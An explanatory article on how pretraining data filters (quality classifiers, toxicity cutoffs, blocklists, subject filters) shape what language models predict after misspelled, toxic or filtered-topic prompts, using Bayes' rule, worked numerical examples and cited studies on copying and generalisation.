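# How language models respond to prompts that their pretraining filter would have rejected

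## What do pretraining filters remove, and which user prompts resemble it?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software generates text by using these probabilities to pick a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, they run it over trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, and adjust its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the style of its training data. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as in an exam paper. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions with good replies, people's preferences between replies, and refusals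 of harmful requests.

Most developers filter web text before pretraining a model on it. A pretraining filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents or tokens from the raw corpus the model will train on. These filters remove spam, broken pages, abuse, bad prose and sometimes entire subjects. User prompts do not pass through such a filter, so they may contain misspellings and insults or ask about a subject the developer removed. The model then has to continue from a kind of text that its training data largely lacked. How it does so affects how well an assistant copes with ordinary sloppy writing and how it handles requests for harmful material.

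### What the filters score

The simplest filters are formatting heuristics, which measure only the surface features of a page. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran several of them over a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their repetition rule drops a document if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short runs of words are duplicates. Their stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight, including "the", "of" and "with". They also measured two complete filtering pipelines. RefinedWeb combines such heuristics, and DCLM-Baseline, an open training set, adds deduplication and a quality classifier.

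| Filter, applied to the raw sample | What it scores | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | A classifier's estimate that the document is in English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Duplicate lines, paragraphs and runs of words | 45.3% |
| Stop words | At least two common English function words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

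The 2.1% survival rate only partly reflects the quality of the prose. The English test alone removes nearly three quarters of the raw tokens, so about one English token in thirteen survives, and some of the other English tokens are removed only because they are duplicates. Mohri and colleagues give a share of about 1% for the dataset as released. Such strict filtering is also open to dispute, because the same experiments suggest that with enough computing power a large model does best on the unfiltered text.

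Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the number of tokens left after each stage of data processing for a model of 501 billion parameters. Reflection started with 100.8 trillion tokens of English web text, excluding pages on mathematics, code and science. Deduplication left 47.0 trillion, heuristics 14.9 trillion and a quality classifier 6.7 trillion, so the heuristics and classifier together kept about one token in seven of the deduplicated text. Reflection also found that the usual heuristics, at their usual thresholds, would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the technical web pages it had decided to keep. Formulas and code do not look like paragraphs, and neither does a user prompt that consists of a pasted error message followed by "why".

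A quality classifier works by comparison instead of counting. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues explain in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026), the developer collects a small set of trusted documents, draws equally many from the crawl, converts each document into a vector of numbers and fits a logistic regression that tells the two groups apart. The regression gives every document x in the crawl a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps only the top-scoring fraction. With a perfect classifier the score would be

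s(x) = T(x) / (T(x) + C(x)),

where T(x) is the probability of the document under the trusted distribution and C(x) its probability under the crawl. Only the ratio of the two matters. A document three times as probable in the trusted set as in the crawl scores 0.75, however rare it is in both, and a document equally common in both scores 0.5. The ranking therefore rewards distance from the average web page as well as closeness to the trusted set. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that "quality" in this sense is something close to similarity of style or domain.

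DCLM's trusted set consists of ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and OpenHermes, a collection of instructions with replies. Both sources pair requests with responses, so the DCLM classifier presumably gives some of its highest scores to questions a chatbot user might type, when they appear with decent answers.

Pipelines define "low quality" differently, so another developer's classifier may rank the same page quite differently. Reflection hand-picked a small set of web documents of clearly good or clearly bad quality and checked how often existing classifiers ranked a good one above a bad one. DCLM's classifier did so about 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's, which looks for educational text, about 52%, while chance would give 50%. These figures probably understate how good the two classifiers are, because Reflection chose hard documents (some were well-written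 pages on taboo subjects) and was arguing for its own classifier, which reached 91%.

Developers use other filters for abuse and obscenity. A word blocklist drops any document that contains a listed word, regardless of context, so it can remove a clinic's page on sexual health along with pornography. A toxicity threshold discards documents that a classifier scores above a cutoff. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely readers are to find the text rude or disrespectful enough to leave a discussion. Subject filters use keywords, a trained classifier or both to remove text on a topic, such as making biological weapons. They are meant to remove even well-written text on that topic, such as a clear textbook chapter. Reflection, for example, filtered harmful content and personal information from Beam's pretraining text.

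All of these filters accept or reject whole documents, while a token filter acts on individual tokens within a document. The developer can either delete the flagged tokens or use loss masking, which keeps them as context for later tokens without training the model to predict them.

### Four kinds of prompt

A prompt might fail a pretraining filter because it is misspelled, poorly written, toxic or about a subject the filter removes, and these reasons are largely unrelated.

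A misspelled prompt is not necessarily poorly written. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) uses a marking scheme for learners' essays that scores mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capitals) and grammar separately from vocabulary, organisation and content. "how do i get my depsoit back from landlrod" has poor mechanics but is clear and specific. Another prompt may have perfect spelling but ramble for a page without making a request. None of the heuristics in the table counts spelling mistakes, so they can count against a document only at the quality classifier, and only to the extent that they are rarer in the trusted set than in the crawl.

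A toxic prompt may insult the assistant or politely ask for an obscene story. A classifier that scores rudeness will catch the insult but can easily miss the request. A prompt on a removed subject may be otherwise unobjectionable, such as a chemistry student's careful question about nerve agents. Some prompts fail a filter without belonging to any of these kinds. For example, "cheap flights lisbon march" is correctly spelled, inoffensive and easy to understand, but a filter that requires stop words would reject it because it contains none.

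### What people type

Two public collections of conversations give some idea of how common such prompts are. For the earlier one, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered a million conversations from a website where visitors try out and compare models. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged at least one message, from the user or the model, in 54,427 of them, or 5.4%. Zheng and colleagues expect the true number to be higher, because they found many harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

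For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats published, and collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They ran two toxicity detectors, Detoxify and OpenAI's classifier, over every message. At least one flagged 10.46% of user turns, and both flagged 3.73%. Detoxify's cutoff was only 0.1, which would tend to inflate the count, though manual checks found that most of the messages flagged by a single detector were toxic. Sexual content made up 88.51% of the user turns that OpenAI's classifier flagged.

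Hostility towards the assistant is much rarer. The typical toxic prompt in these collections asks for toxic text rather than attacking the assistant. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 1.5 million user turns, using OpenAI's classifier and a lexicon of insults, threats and jailbreak phrases (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). The classifier alone flagged 3.65% of turns, and the two together flagged 4.96%. To estimate false alarms, they had a language model label samples of the flagged turns, and one researcher checked some of the labels. After that correction, mistreatment aimed at the assistant came to 0.90% of turns. About half of the lexicon's correct hits were coercion or sexual solicitation, not insults.

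Neither collection is a fair sample of chatbot use. Ai2, the institute that hosts WildChat, notes that its users were mostly developers or people connected to the IT sector, and lists anonymity as a possible cause of toxicity. Many flagged messages are also repeats. Of those that Zeng and colleagues counted, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier one, and in WildChat 211 users sent a single erotica template 3,903 times. Rates also vary by model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of conversations with user harassment ranged from 0.54% for Anthropic's claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. Most of that difference was already present in the user's first message, before the model had replied. Base models and "uncensored" ones attract the people who write such prompts, so the models with the least post-training probably receive a higher proportion of them.

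There is less data on spelling. In *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a language model available over WhatsApp, 9% of free-form queries had spelling errors and 11% were lists of keywords instead of sentences. *PromptSet* (2024) estimated that roughly one in eight prompts that programmers had written into their software contained a typo. This estimate is an extrapolation, because a spelling checker flagged about 17,000 candidate errors and only 200 were checked by hand, of which 33–40% were real.

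People also seem to take less care when they write to a machine. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher on grammar and 14.5% higher on politeness than messages to language-model assistants. Researchers who test models on simulated users can miss this. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic grammar checker over a thousand real conversations and simulated versions of the same tasks. Real users had three to nearly five times the error rate of users simulated by GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3. Users simulated by GPT-5.2 had error rates close to or slightly above those of real users, either because that model imitates human mistakes or because the checker also counts things that are not mistakes.

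None of these studies ran a pretraining filter over the prompts. Moderation flags and spelling counts are only rough proxies, because a moderation classifier is not a pretraining toxicity filter and no heuristic in the table above checks spelling. The share of real prompts that the DCLM classifier would reject is unknown.

### Rejecting a document and rejecting a string

Running the filter on user prompts would show little about what the model had learned from. Filters are designed for documents, and the average prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M is 69.5 tokens long, so many harmless prompts would fail for being short. "The filter would have rejected this prompt" can also mean several things, and this test covers only the literal meaning, in which the filter treats the prompt as a complete document.

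It helps to think of a prompt as a prefix, the text that the model must continue. The acceptance probability of a prefix, h, is the fraction of documents in the raw corpus starting with it that pass the filter. Suppose a forum page opens with a misspelled question about a dripping boiler. The question alone would fail the filter, but if a plumber answers it at length and in good English, the whole page may well pass. The value of h for that opening is therefore comfortably above zero. A blocklist rejects any document that contains a listed word, so h is exactly zero once such a word has appeared.

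A sentence that a filter would remove on its own can also reach the training data inside a longer document. A newspaper's report of a harassment trial may quote the defendant's messages word for word, but the toxicity score for the whole article will probably stay under the cutoff, so the model trains on the abuse along with the reporting. Subject filters similarly let through passing mentions in documents about something else, as well as documents that the classifier misses. Only a blocklist keeps a string out of the training text altogether, and only if the string contains a listed word in the listed spelling.

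Token filters keep the document and filter only the flagged text within it. The article about the trial stays in the corpus, but the filter deletes or masks the quoted messages. The model still gets masked messages as context for the journalist's next sentence, but it never learns to produce them.

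## What would a perfectly trained model predict after such a prompt?

If a model fits its training data perfectly and its filter accepts or rejects whole documents, Bayes' rule gives the model's exact predictions. These depend on the acceptance probability h, and they differ greatly between prompts that usually open an acceptable document and prompts that hardly ever do. No real model fits its data perfectly, but the ideal case shows whether a filter should make each continuation more or less likely, and by how much at most.

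### Conditioning on acceptance

Pretraining lowers a model's loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. If 3% of the documents that begin "My boiler keeps" continue with "dripping", the best probability for "dripping" is 3%. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a language model as a probability measure on passages of text. Conditioning that measure on the words already written gives the probabilities for the next word.

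The frequencies the model matches depend on how the developer collected the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the collection process to a camera pointed at the world. The camera covers every step between an event and a token in the training data, from people writing about the event online to developers scraping and filtering their pages. On this view, the model predicts what would come next given that the prompt had reached the training data. A perfectly fitted model therefore continues a prompt as the opening of a document that the filter accepted, even if the filter rejects nearly every document that opens that way.

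Let p describe the raw corpus. The model trained on accepted documents gives each token its probability in the raw corpus, on the further condition that the whole document passes. By Bayes' rule,

P(token | prefix, accepted) = P(token | prefix) × P(accepted | prefix + token) / P(accepted | prefix).

The first term on the right is p(token | prefix), and the other two are values of h. So the model predicts

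p(token | prefix) × h(prefix + token) / h(prefix).

A perfectly trained model would give each token its raw probability, multiplied by the chance of acceptance after the token and divided by the chance before it. Tokens therefore become more likely if they raise the document's chance of acceptance and less likely if they lower it.

Mathematicians call this reweighting Doob's h-transform. It conditions a random process on an event that may depend on the process's whole course. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove the formula for language models whose output must obey a formal grammar, such as a programming language's. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) uses a version for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. For a pretraining filter, only the event changes, from "the output is grammatical"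 to "the document passes the filter".

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that leads to the same result and may be easier to picture. A model that matches the raw data perfectly generates documents, the filter removes those that fail, and a second model is trained on the rest. With perfect training, the second model is identical to one trained on the filtered corpus. For a single prompt, this amounts to having the first model generate complete continuations until one passes the filter, which takes 1/h attempts on average.

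That also suggests estimating h by generating many continuations with a model of the raw corpus and calculating the fraction that pass. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, did something close to this with an 8-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They trained predictors to estimate, from the text so far, the chance that the finished story's readability score would fall in a given range. If the event were acceptance by a filter, that chance would be h.

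Because acceptance depends on the whole document, the reweighting begins before anything objectionable appears. Alpay and Senturk give a small example with two possible first tokens, a and b, which the raw model picks 60% and 40% of the time. Text that starts with a turns out acceptable 10% of the time, and text that starts with b only 1% of the time. A rule that blocks a token only when no acceptable text can follow it would leave b at 40%. Conditioning on acceptance gives

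0.4 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 6.25%.

Filtering probably makes the phrase "I'm not racist, but" rarer in a corpus. The phrase contains no offensive word, but the text that follows it would often fail a toxicity filter. A perfect model of the filtered corpus would therefore produce the phrase less often than a perfect model of the unfiltered corpus.

A model that picks one token at a time can, in principle, take account of how a document ends. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) establishes a one-to-one correspondence between next-token predictors and models that score whole sequences, so some next-token predictor represents the filtered distribution exactly. This does not guarantee that training will find that predictor.

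### How far a probability can move

An acceptance probability cannot exceed 1, so filtering can make a token at most 1/h(prefix) times as likely as it was in the raw corpus. This limit is about 1.11 when h(prefix) is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.02.

The same ceiling applies to a whole continuation. Multiplying the ratios for successive tokens cancels every intermediate value of h, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Small increases over 500 tokens therefore cannot compound to a total above 1/h, where h is the value at the prompt.

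A token's probability has no matching floor, because a token that guarantees rejection falls to zero. But the filter removes only a share 1 − h of the raw continuations, so no outcome's probability can fall by more than 1 − h in absolute terms. If h is 0.9 and 8% of the raw continuations were abusive, the filter could have removed all of them. If 60% were abusive, at least 55% of the filtered model's continuations will be abusive too. Steering back can therefore be strong only where rejection was likely.

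But a low h doesn't by itself change the model's predictions. If a filter rejects 98% of documents at random, h is 0.02 after every prefix, all the ratios equal 1, and the filtered model behaves exactly like the raw one. The probabilities change only when h differs among the possible next tokens. Alpay and Senturk measure this difference by the ratio of the highest h to the lowest among those tokens. If that ratio is 1.5, no probability can change by more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction, however low h is.

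This matters for the strictest pipelines. With no prefix, h is the share of documents that the filter keeps. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4, a cleaned web corpus, by toxicity score and kept 85%, 57% or 22% of the documents at three different cutoffs, so the ceilings at the start of a document were about 1.2, 1.8 and 4.5. DCLM-Baseline keeps 2% of raw tokens, so its ceiling is near 50 with no prefix and around 13 once the opening is clearly in English. These figures are rough because shares of tokens and shares of documents differ. Some of the remaining factor of 13 comes from deduplication, which works more like the lottery, because the next word usually has little to do with whether another copy of the page exists.

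Re and colleagues also prove a property that makes "steering back" precise. If the raw model generates the next token, the expected value of h afterward equals its current value, so raw text on average moves neither toward acceptance nor away from it. The filtered model gives extra weight to exactly the tokens that raise h, so it is expected to increase h whenever the possible next tokens would lead to different values of h.

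### An insult and its possible continuations

Suppose that a document in the raw corpus opens with an insult. In 70% of cases more abuse follows, and the filter accepts 1% of those documents. In 10% the next words show that the insult was a quotation, and the filter accepts 60%. In the remaining 20% the writer turns civil, and the filter accepts 30%. These numbers are invented, but they are in the order one would expect from a toxicity filter. The acceptance probability of the insult is

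h = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.127,

and the share of abuse after filtering is 0.007 / 0.127, or 5.5%.

| What follows the insult | Raw corpus | Filter accepts 1% of the abuse | Filter accepts 10% of the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| More abuse | 70% | 5.5% | 37% |
| The insult was a quotation | 10% | 47% | 32% |
| The writer turns civil | 20% | 47% | 32% |

The filtered model steers strongly back toward documents that pass the filter. Once the kind of continuation is clear, the average chance that the document passes has risen from 0.127 to 0.43 under the filtered model, whereas it would have stayed at 0.127 under the raw model.

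The last column shows how fragile the effect is. A filter that catches 90% of abusive documents still leaves abuse as the most common continuation, at 37%, because abuse was very common after the insult before filtering, and the filter also rejects 40% of the quotations and 70% of the civil turns. The effect depends on the acceptance rate for abuse relative to the rates for the alternatives, and that ratio becomes ten times higher when the filter misses ten times as much abuse.

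*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) contains a real case of the same arithmetic, with chess games in place of web pages. The experimenters discarded games in which a check occurs and drew replacements from the same stream. Their formula for what survives the filter implies that about 94% of the games contained a check. If the filter caught 90% of these games, positions in check would still be 66% as frequent as before, because most of the replacements also contain checks and a tenth of those get through.

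### Reinterpretation as quotation

In the strict version of the example, a civil turn after the insult is 2.4 times as likely as in the raw corpus, and quotation is 4.7 times as likely. An ideal model trained on clean text therefore gives more probability to a calm response, but also to the insult being part of a different kind of document, one that quotes it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this step "back inference", meaning that the model's predictions reflect the hidden circumstances most likely to have produced the text it is given. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) offers a simple way to formalise the idea, in which every document has a latent context that sets its own next-token probabilities. A perfect model averages over the contexts that fit the prefix. Filtering changes this average by changing how likely each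 context is given the prefix (reinterpretation) and which continuations are likely within each context (correction of tone).

For an insult, the first change can be large because accepted documents that contain one, such as court reports, novels, advice columns and moderation rules, often quote it. If the prompt is "You are a worthless piece of garbage", a likely continuation in accepted text is a closing quotation mark followed by "read the first message the councillor received". If a user typed the insult to a base model, it would continue the text in the third person rather than apologize or insult the user back.

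The next sentence may also be abusive. A newspaper article that quotes one abusive message may quote a second and still pass the filter. The usual test of toxic continuations, which Welbl and colleagues also ran, scores only the next 20 tokens, and a classifier could well score the second message as toxic. A model that has learned its filtered training data perfectly can therefore still produce some toxic continuations.

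Reinterpretation gives better results for some other prompts. Most accepted documents that open with a badly spelled question about a boiler are forum pages with a good answer, so the same mechanism makes a good answer more likely. A sentence with several glaring errors might instead come from a worksheet for language learners, in which case the likely continuation is a list of corrections. The filter determines which contexts are available, but the model's use of them depends on the information it has. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect of this information with a model that has to explain why someone moved away from the San Francisco area. A model with little information about him may predict that he returned to his family. If it also has the information that he grew up there, it might predict that he left because of an earthquake.

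### A limit on average toxicity

The insult example leaves out length. Suppose that a filter works out the mean toxicity of a document's tokens and rejects the document if the mean is above 0.1. The document opens with 20 tokens of abuse that score 0.9 each, and everything after them scores 0.05. With n tokens in total, it passes if

(20 × 0.9 + (n − 20) × 0.05) / n ≤ 0.1,

which works out to n ≥ 340. The opening needs at least 320 tokens of clean text to make up for it, or 16 clean tokens for each toxic one.

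An ideal model trained on the accepted documents would therefore never stop before token 340 after such a prompt. In the raw corpus, many documents that open with abuse are probably short comments. The filter rejects all of these, so the end-of-document token has zero probability until the text is long enough. A developer who looked only at the tone of the output would miss this effect on its length.

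The clean text also doesn't have to start straight away. The model could add ten more tokens of abuse at the same score, and the document would still pass if it ran to 510 tokens. The limit rules out a high proportion of abuse, so each further toxic token has to be offset by more clean text later. If few raw documents of this kind grow that long, continuing the abuse lowers h a lot, and the pull towards clean text is strong. If long documents are common, the pull is weak at first.

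The result also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.2, the shortest passing document has 114 tokens. With a cutoff of 0.05, no length is enough, because the clean text itself scores 0.05 and can't bring the mean down that far. Welbl and colleagues used the same three cutoffs on C4, but applied them to a classifier's score for the document, which may not behave like an average over tokens. The lengths here therefore only illustrate the mechanism.

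Some filters use only part of each document. For its experiments on web text, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* used a subject classifier that takes only a document's first 512 tokens as input. If such a classifier were the whole filter, text after token 512 could not affect acceptance. Beyond that point h would stay constant, every ratio would equal 1, and the ideal filtered model would predict exactly what the raw model predicts. After a prompt longer than 512 tokens, filtering would therefore not steer the continuation back toward acceptable text, even if the prompt's last line were the kind of text the filter is meant to remove.

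### Prompts that no accepted document contains

The formula divides by h(prefix), which is zero when the prompt contains any word on a blocklist. Welbl and colleagues note that C4's developers used such a list, made up of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. For these prompts the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. In statistical terms, the prompt lies outside the support of the training data, the set of texts that have some chance of appearing in it.

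Perfect training does not determine the prediction, because no training document contains the prefix, so what the model predicts after it cannot affect the loss. Two models could both fit the accepted documents perfectly and disagree completely about what follows a listed word. Re and colleagues need their probabilities to be defined everywhere, so they adopt the convention that the text ends after a prefix of probability zero, but this convention does not predict what a trained network will do. That depends on how the network generalises from other text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a network can even reproduce removed text word for word after every sequence that shared a listed run of tokens with the target has been filtered out.

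A very small change can move a prompt into the support. A slur with one letter replaced by an asterisk may not be on the list, in which case h is above zero and the formula applies. Both versions mean the same thing to a reader, but the theory makes a definite prediction only for the one with the asterisk.

For almost every prompt of more than a few words, even the raw corpus contains no document that begins with it. To cover such prompts, p and h have to describe the process that produces web pages, of which the corpus is a finite sample. This is a reasonable idealisation for "how do i get my depsoit back from landlrod", because many similar questions exist and some of them pass the filter. As h approaches zero, there are fewer accepted examples from which to determine the formula's answer.

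### How real training differs

The derivation assumes that the model reads each document from the beginning. In practice, developers often cut their text into windows of fixed length, and many windows begin mid-document. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) describes such a model as estimating the probability of a run of consecutive tokens taken at random. Bayes' rule still holds, but h must now be the share of a passage's occurrences in the raw text, at any position, that fall inside accepted documents.

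This can make a large difference for toxic text. If the limit is again 0.1 and 2,000 tokens of clean text scoring 0.05 come before the 20 toxic tokens, the mean is 0.058, and the document passes even if it ends there. A model that receives only the toxic tokens cannot tell whether they began a document or came late in one, so its prediction is an average over both cases. In the second case the document can pass without more clean text, so the filter shifts the average prediction less towards clean text. If the developer puts a special token at the start of every document and every prompt, the model can tell the cases apart, and the original formula applies.

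Chat formatting is a larger departure. An assistant receives the user's words inside a template that marks where each person's turn begins and ends. Such markers are rare on web pages, so the acceptance probability of the bare insult is a poor guide to that of the text the model is actually given. The template presumably also makes the insult less likely to be read as a quotation, since it marks the insult as a message from a user awaiting a reply. Post-training then changes the predictions directly. Hubinger and colleagues find the predictive view plausible for current language models in general, but are unsure that it best describes models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards the replies people prefer. The derivation therefore applies primarily to base models, and to assistants only to the extent that they still behave like their base models.

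The assumption of perfect fit may also fail. Blondel and colleagues show that the right next-token predictor exists, but a network of practical size may be unable to compute it. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a 2021 result that some next-token probabilities need more than polynomial computing resources and are NP-hard even to approximate, so no efficient method for them is likely to exist. Those are worst cases, and estimating whether a page will be rejected is probably much easier, but the network has to learn to do this from accepted pages alone.

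Loss is a poor check on whether training has succeeded. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter gives every document at least some small chance of acceptance, applying it to the raw model's output raises the per-token loss on a document by at most the negative logarithm of that chance divided by the document's length in tokens. With a minimum chance of one in 100 million and a document of 1,000 tokens, the increase is at most 0.018 per token, compared with a loss of 2.40 for their standard model. Two models can therefore have nearly the same average loss and still continue an insult in very different ways.

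The model's fit is likely to be worst where the formula predicts the most steering. Filtering multiplies a prefix's frequency by h(prefix) divided by the overall share of documents kept. If a filter keeps 57% of documents, an opening with an h of 0.02 becomes about 28 times rarer in the training text than in the raw corpus. Under the formula, some continuations of that opening can become up to 50 times as likely, but the network has only one twenty-eighth as many examples from which to learn which ones.

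## What does a real network do when its training text contained nothing like the prompt?

Training does not determine what a network predicts after text outside the support of its training data, as *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) also notes. Training supplies few examples where the acceptance probability h is tiny. In both cases, the network's output depends on how it generalises.

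An older experiment suggests how much two models' predictions can differ after text that neither trained on. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles, then trained a 4-layer one on text that the larger model had generated. The distance between the two models' next-word predictions was nearly 1.9 times as large after text with its words shuffled, which neither had trained on, as after intact text. The predictions differed even after intact text because the small model fitted its training data badly.

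At least four behaviours are plausible, and a single continuation can show more than one.

| Behaviour | Mechanism | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the prompt's style | Parts of the network repeat patterns from earlier in the text | The more typos or insults in the prompt, the more in the continuation |
| Reverting to typical training text | The prompt's signal fades inside the network and leaves its defaults | Very different prompts get similar continuations, from the first token on |
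| Recovering gradually | The model's own clean output fills the context | The text is poor at first and improves with distance from the prompt |
| Breaking down | The prompt activates irrelevant features, or copying feeds on itself | Loops or irrelevant text that does not improve with length |

### Generalising from related text

A network may not need these fallbacks if the remaining text contains enough evidence about what is missing. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) tested this with grammar in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*. From about 3 million Wikipedia sentences, they made 15 filtered corpora, each without a particular construction or without certain words in that construction. One corpus excluded every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", but kept such phrases in objects.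 They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network), all with about 67 million parameters, on each filtered corpus and on the full one. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences that differed only in a grammatical detail, counting a pair as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

On pairs that tested the missing construction, filtering lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points for the transformers and 5.4 for the LSTMs. The transformers still got 69% right and the LSTMs 67%, where guessing gives 50%. Some losses were much larger, and they show that two kinds of network can generalise quite differently from the same filtered text. When the training text had no sentences in which words like "ever" follow "only", the transformers lost 29 points and the LSTMs 7. Removing prepositional phrases from subjects lowered the transformers'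 accuracy by 8 points and the LSTMs' by 23.

Filtering also tended to shrink the gap in log probability between the two sentences, even where the model still ranked them correctly. That matters more for generating text than for judging it, because the gap determines how often sampling produces the wrong form.

In a follow-up from October 2026, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues looked for the sentences that make this generalisation possible. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if a given training sentence counted for more or less. For each of the same 15 phenomena, they picked out the 60,000 most influential sentences that the filter would have left in, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained without them. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar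 word frequency. The influential sentences met some of the filter's structural conditions 4.7 times as often as the random ones.

A model's ability to handle missing text therefore depends heavily on having seen similar text, and a pretraining filter may remove that as well. A quality classifier that rejects a badly misspelled page will probably reject many slightly misspelled ones too. The grammar experiments are also an easy case because their test sentences are ordinary English, much closer to Wikipedia than an insult or a string of keywords, and the models only had to rank two finished sentences. Dai and colleagues cite several other studies in which language models failed to generalise to a missing construction.

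### Copying the prompt

A transformer uses components called attention heads to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If a prompt contains "landlrod" and the model has just written "land", such a head makes "lrod" more likely. The misspelling need not have appeared in training, because the pattern comes from the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that this mechanism can work on unfamiliar text, provided that the later part of the text resembles the earlier part.

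A network trained only on filtered, well-edited pages will still learn to continue text in the manner of what came before, because those pages are consistent too. Names recur, and a page that begins as a recipe usually stays one. Inferring the kind of source from the first tokens also lowers the loss, as Riechers and colleagues show for training text from several sources. The network may therefore continue a prompt full of slang in the same style.

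Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a minimal copying task and found that the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences that they could learn only from the context when the output of every induction head was set to zero. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than with those heads active. Switching off an equal number of other heads made little difference.

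Mistakes in the context also tend to produce more mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 models and measured performance drops of 10–20% across eight reasoning tasks. The new errors resembled the old ones in structure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that the more errors the experimenters planted in a model's record of its earlier turns, the lower its accuracy at turn 100, as we would expect if models copy from their context. Larger models were no less affected. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on each problem with and without errors in the context. For two small Gemma models, accuracy after ten earlier wrong answers had almost no correlation with accuracy without them, so the models could now fail problems they had solved reliably. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was still 0.70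 after one wrong statement from the user.

All three concern wrong answers, which pretraining filters mostly let through. They are evidence that models tend to follow whatever is in the context, but they can't establish how strong that tendency is for text that a filter has removed.

### Reverting to typical text

The main evidence for reversion comes from image classifiers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, or sketches for a network trained on photographs. They compared the predictions with the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

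f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the loss. For a classifier, f* is simply the share of each class in the training data. The less the inputs resembled the training data, the closer the predictions came to f*.

Kang and colleagues traced this to two properties of the networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant, the bias. Unfamiliar inputs fitted the weight matrices poorly, so their signal shrank from layer to layer until the biases dominated the output. A trained network's biases alone produced something close to f*. Adversarial inputs, designed to mislead the network, were an exception to this pattern.

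*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that simple feedforward networks, in a standard theoretical setting, instead extrapolate along straight lines, so their outputs can grow without limit. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the difference between the two results to architecture, since outputs can grow this way only in a network with unbounded output and no normalisation layers. A language model has normalisation layers, and its output is a set of probabilities that must add up to 1, so it is one of the networks that can settle on a default, though this doesn't prove that it will.

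Applied literally to a language model, Kang and colleagues' result implies a jumble of common words rather than typical text. The best constant prediction for the next token is each token's frequency in the training data, where commas, "the" and "of" rank near the top, and a model that had fully reverted to this prediction would draw every token from those frequencies. A fluent but irrelevant paragraph would require the prompt's influence to fade while the last few tokens still shape the next one. Kang and colleagues' only test on text used a classifier of Amazon reviews, which generates nothing, so it can't show whether this partial reversion occurs.

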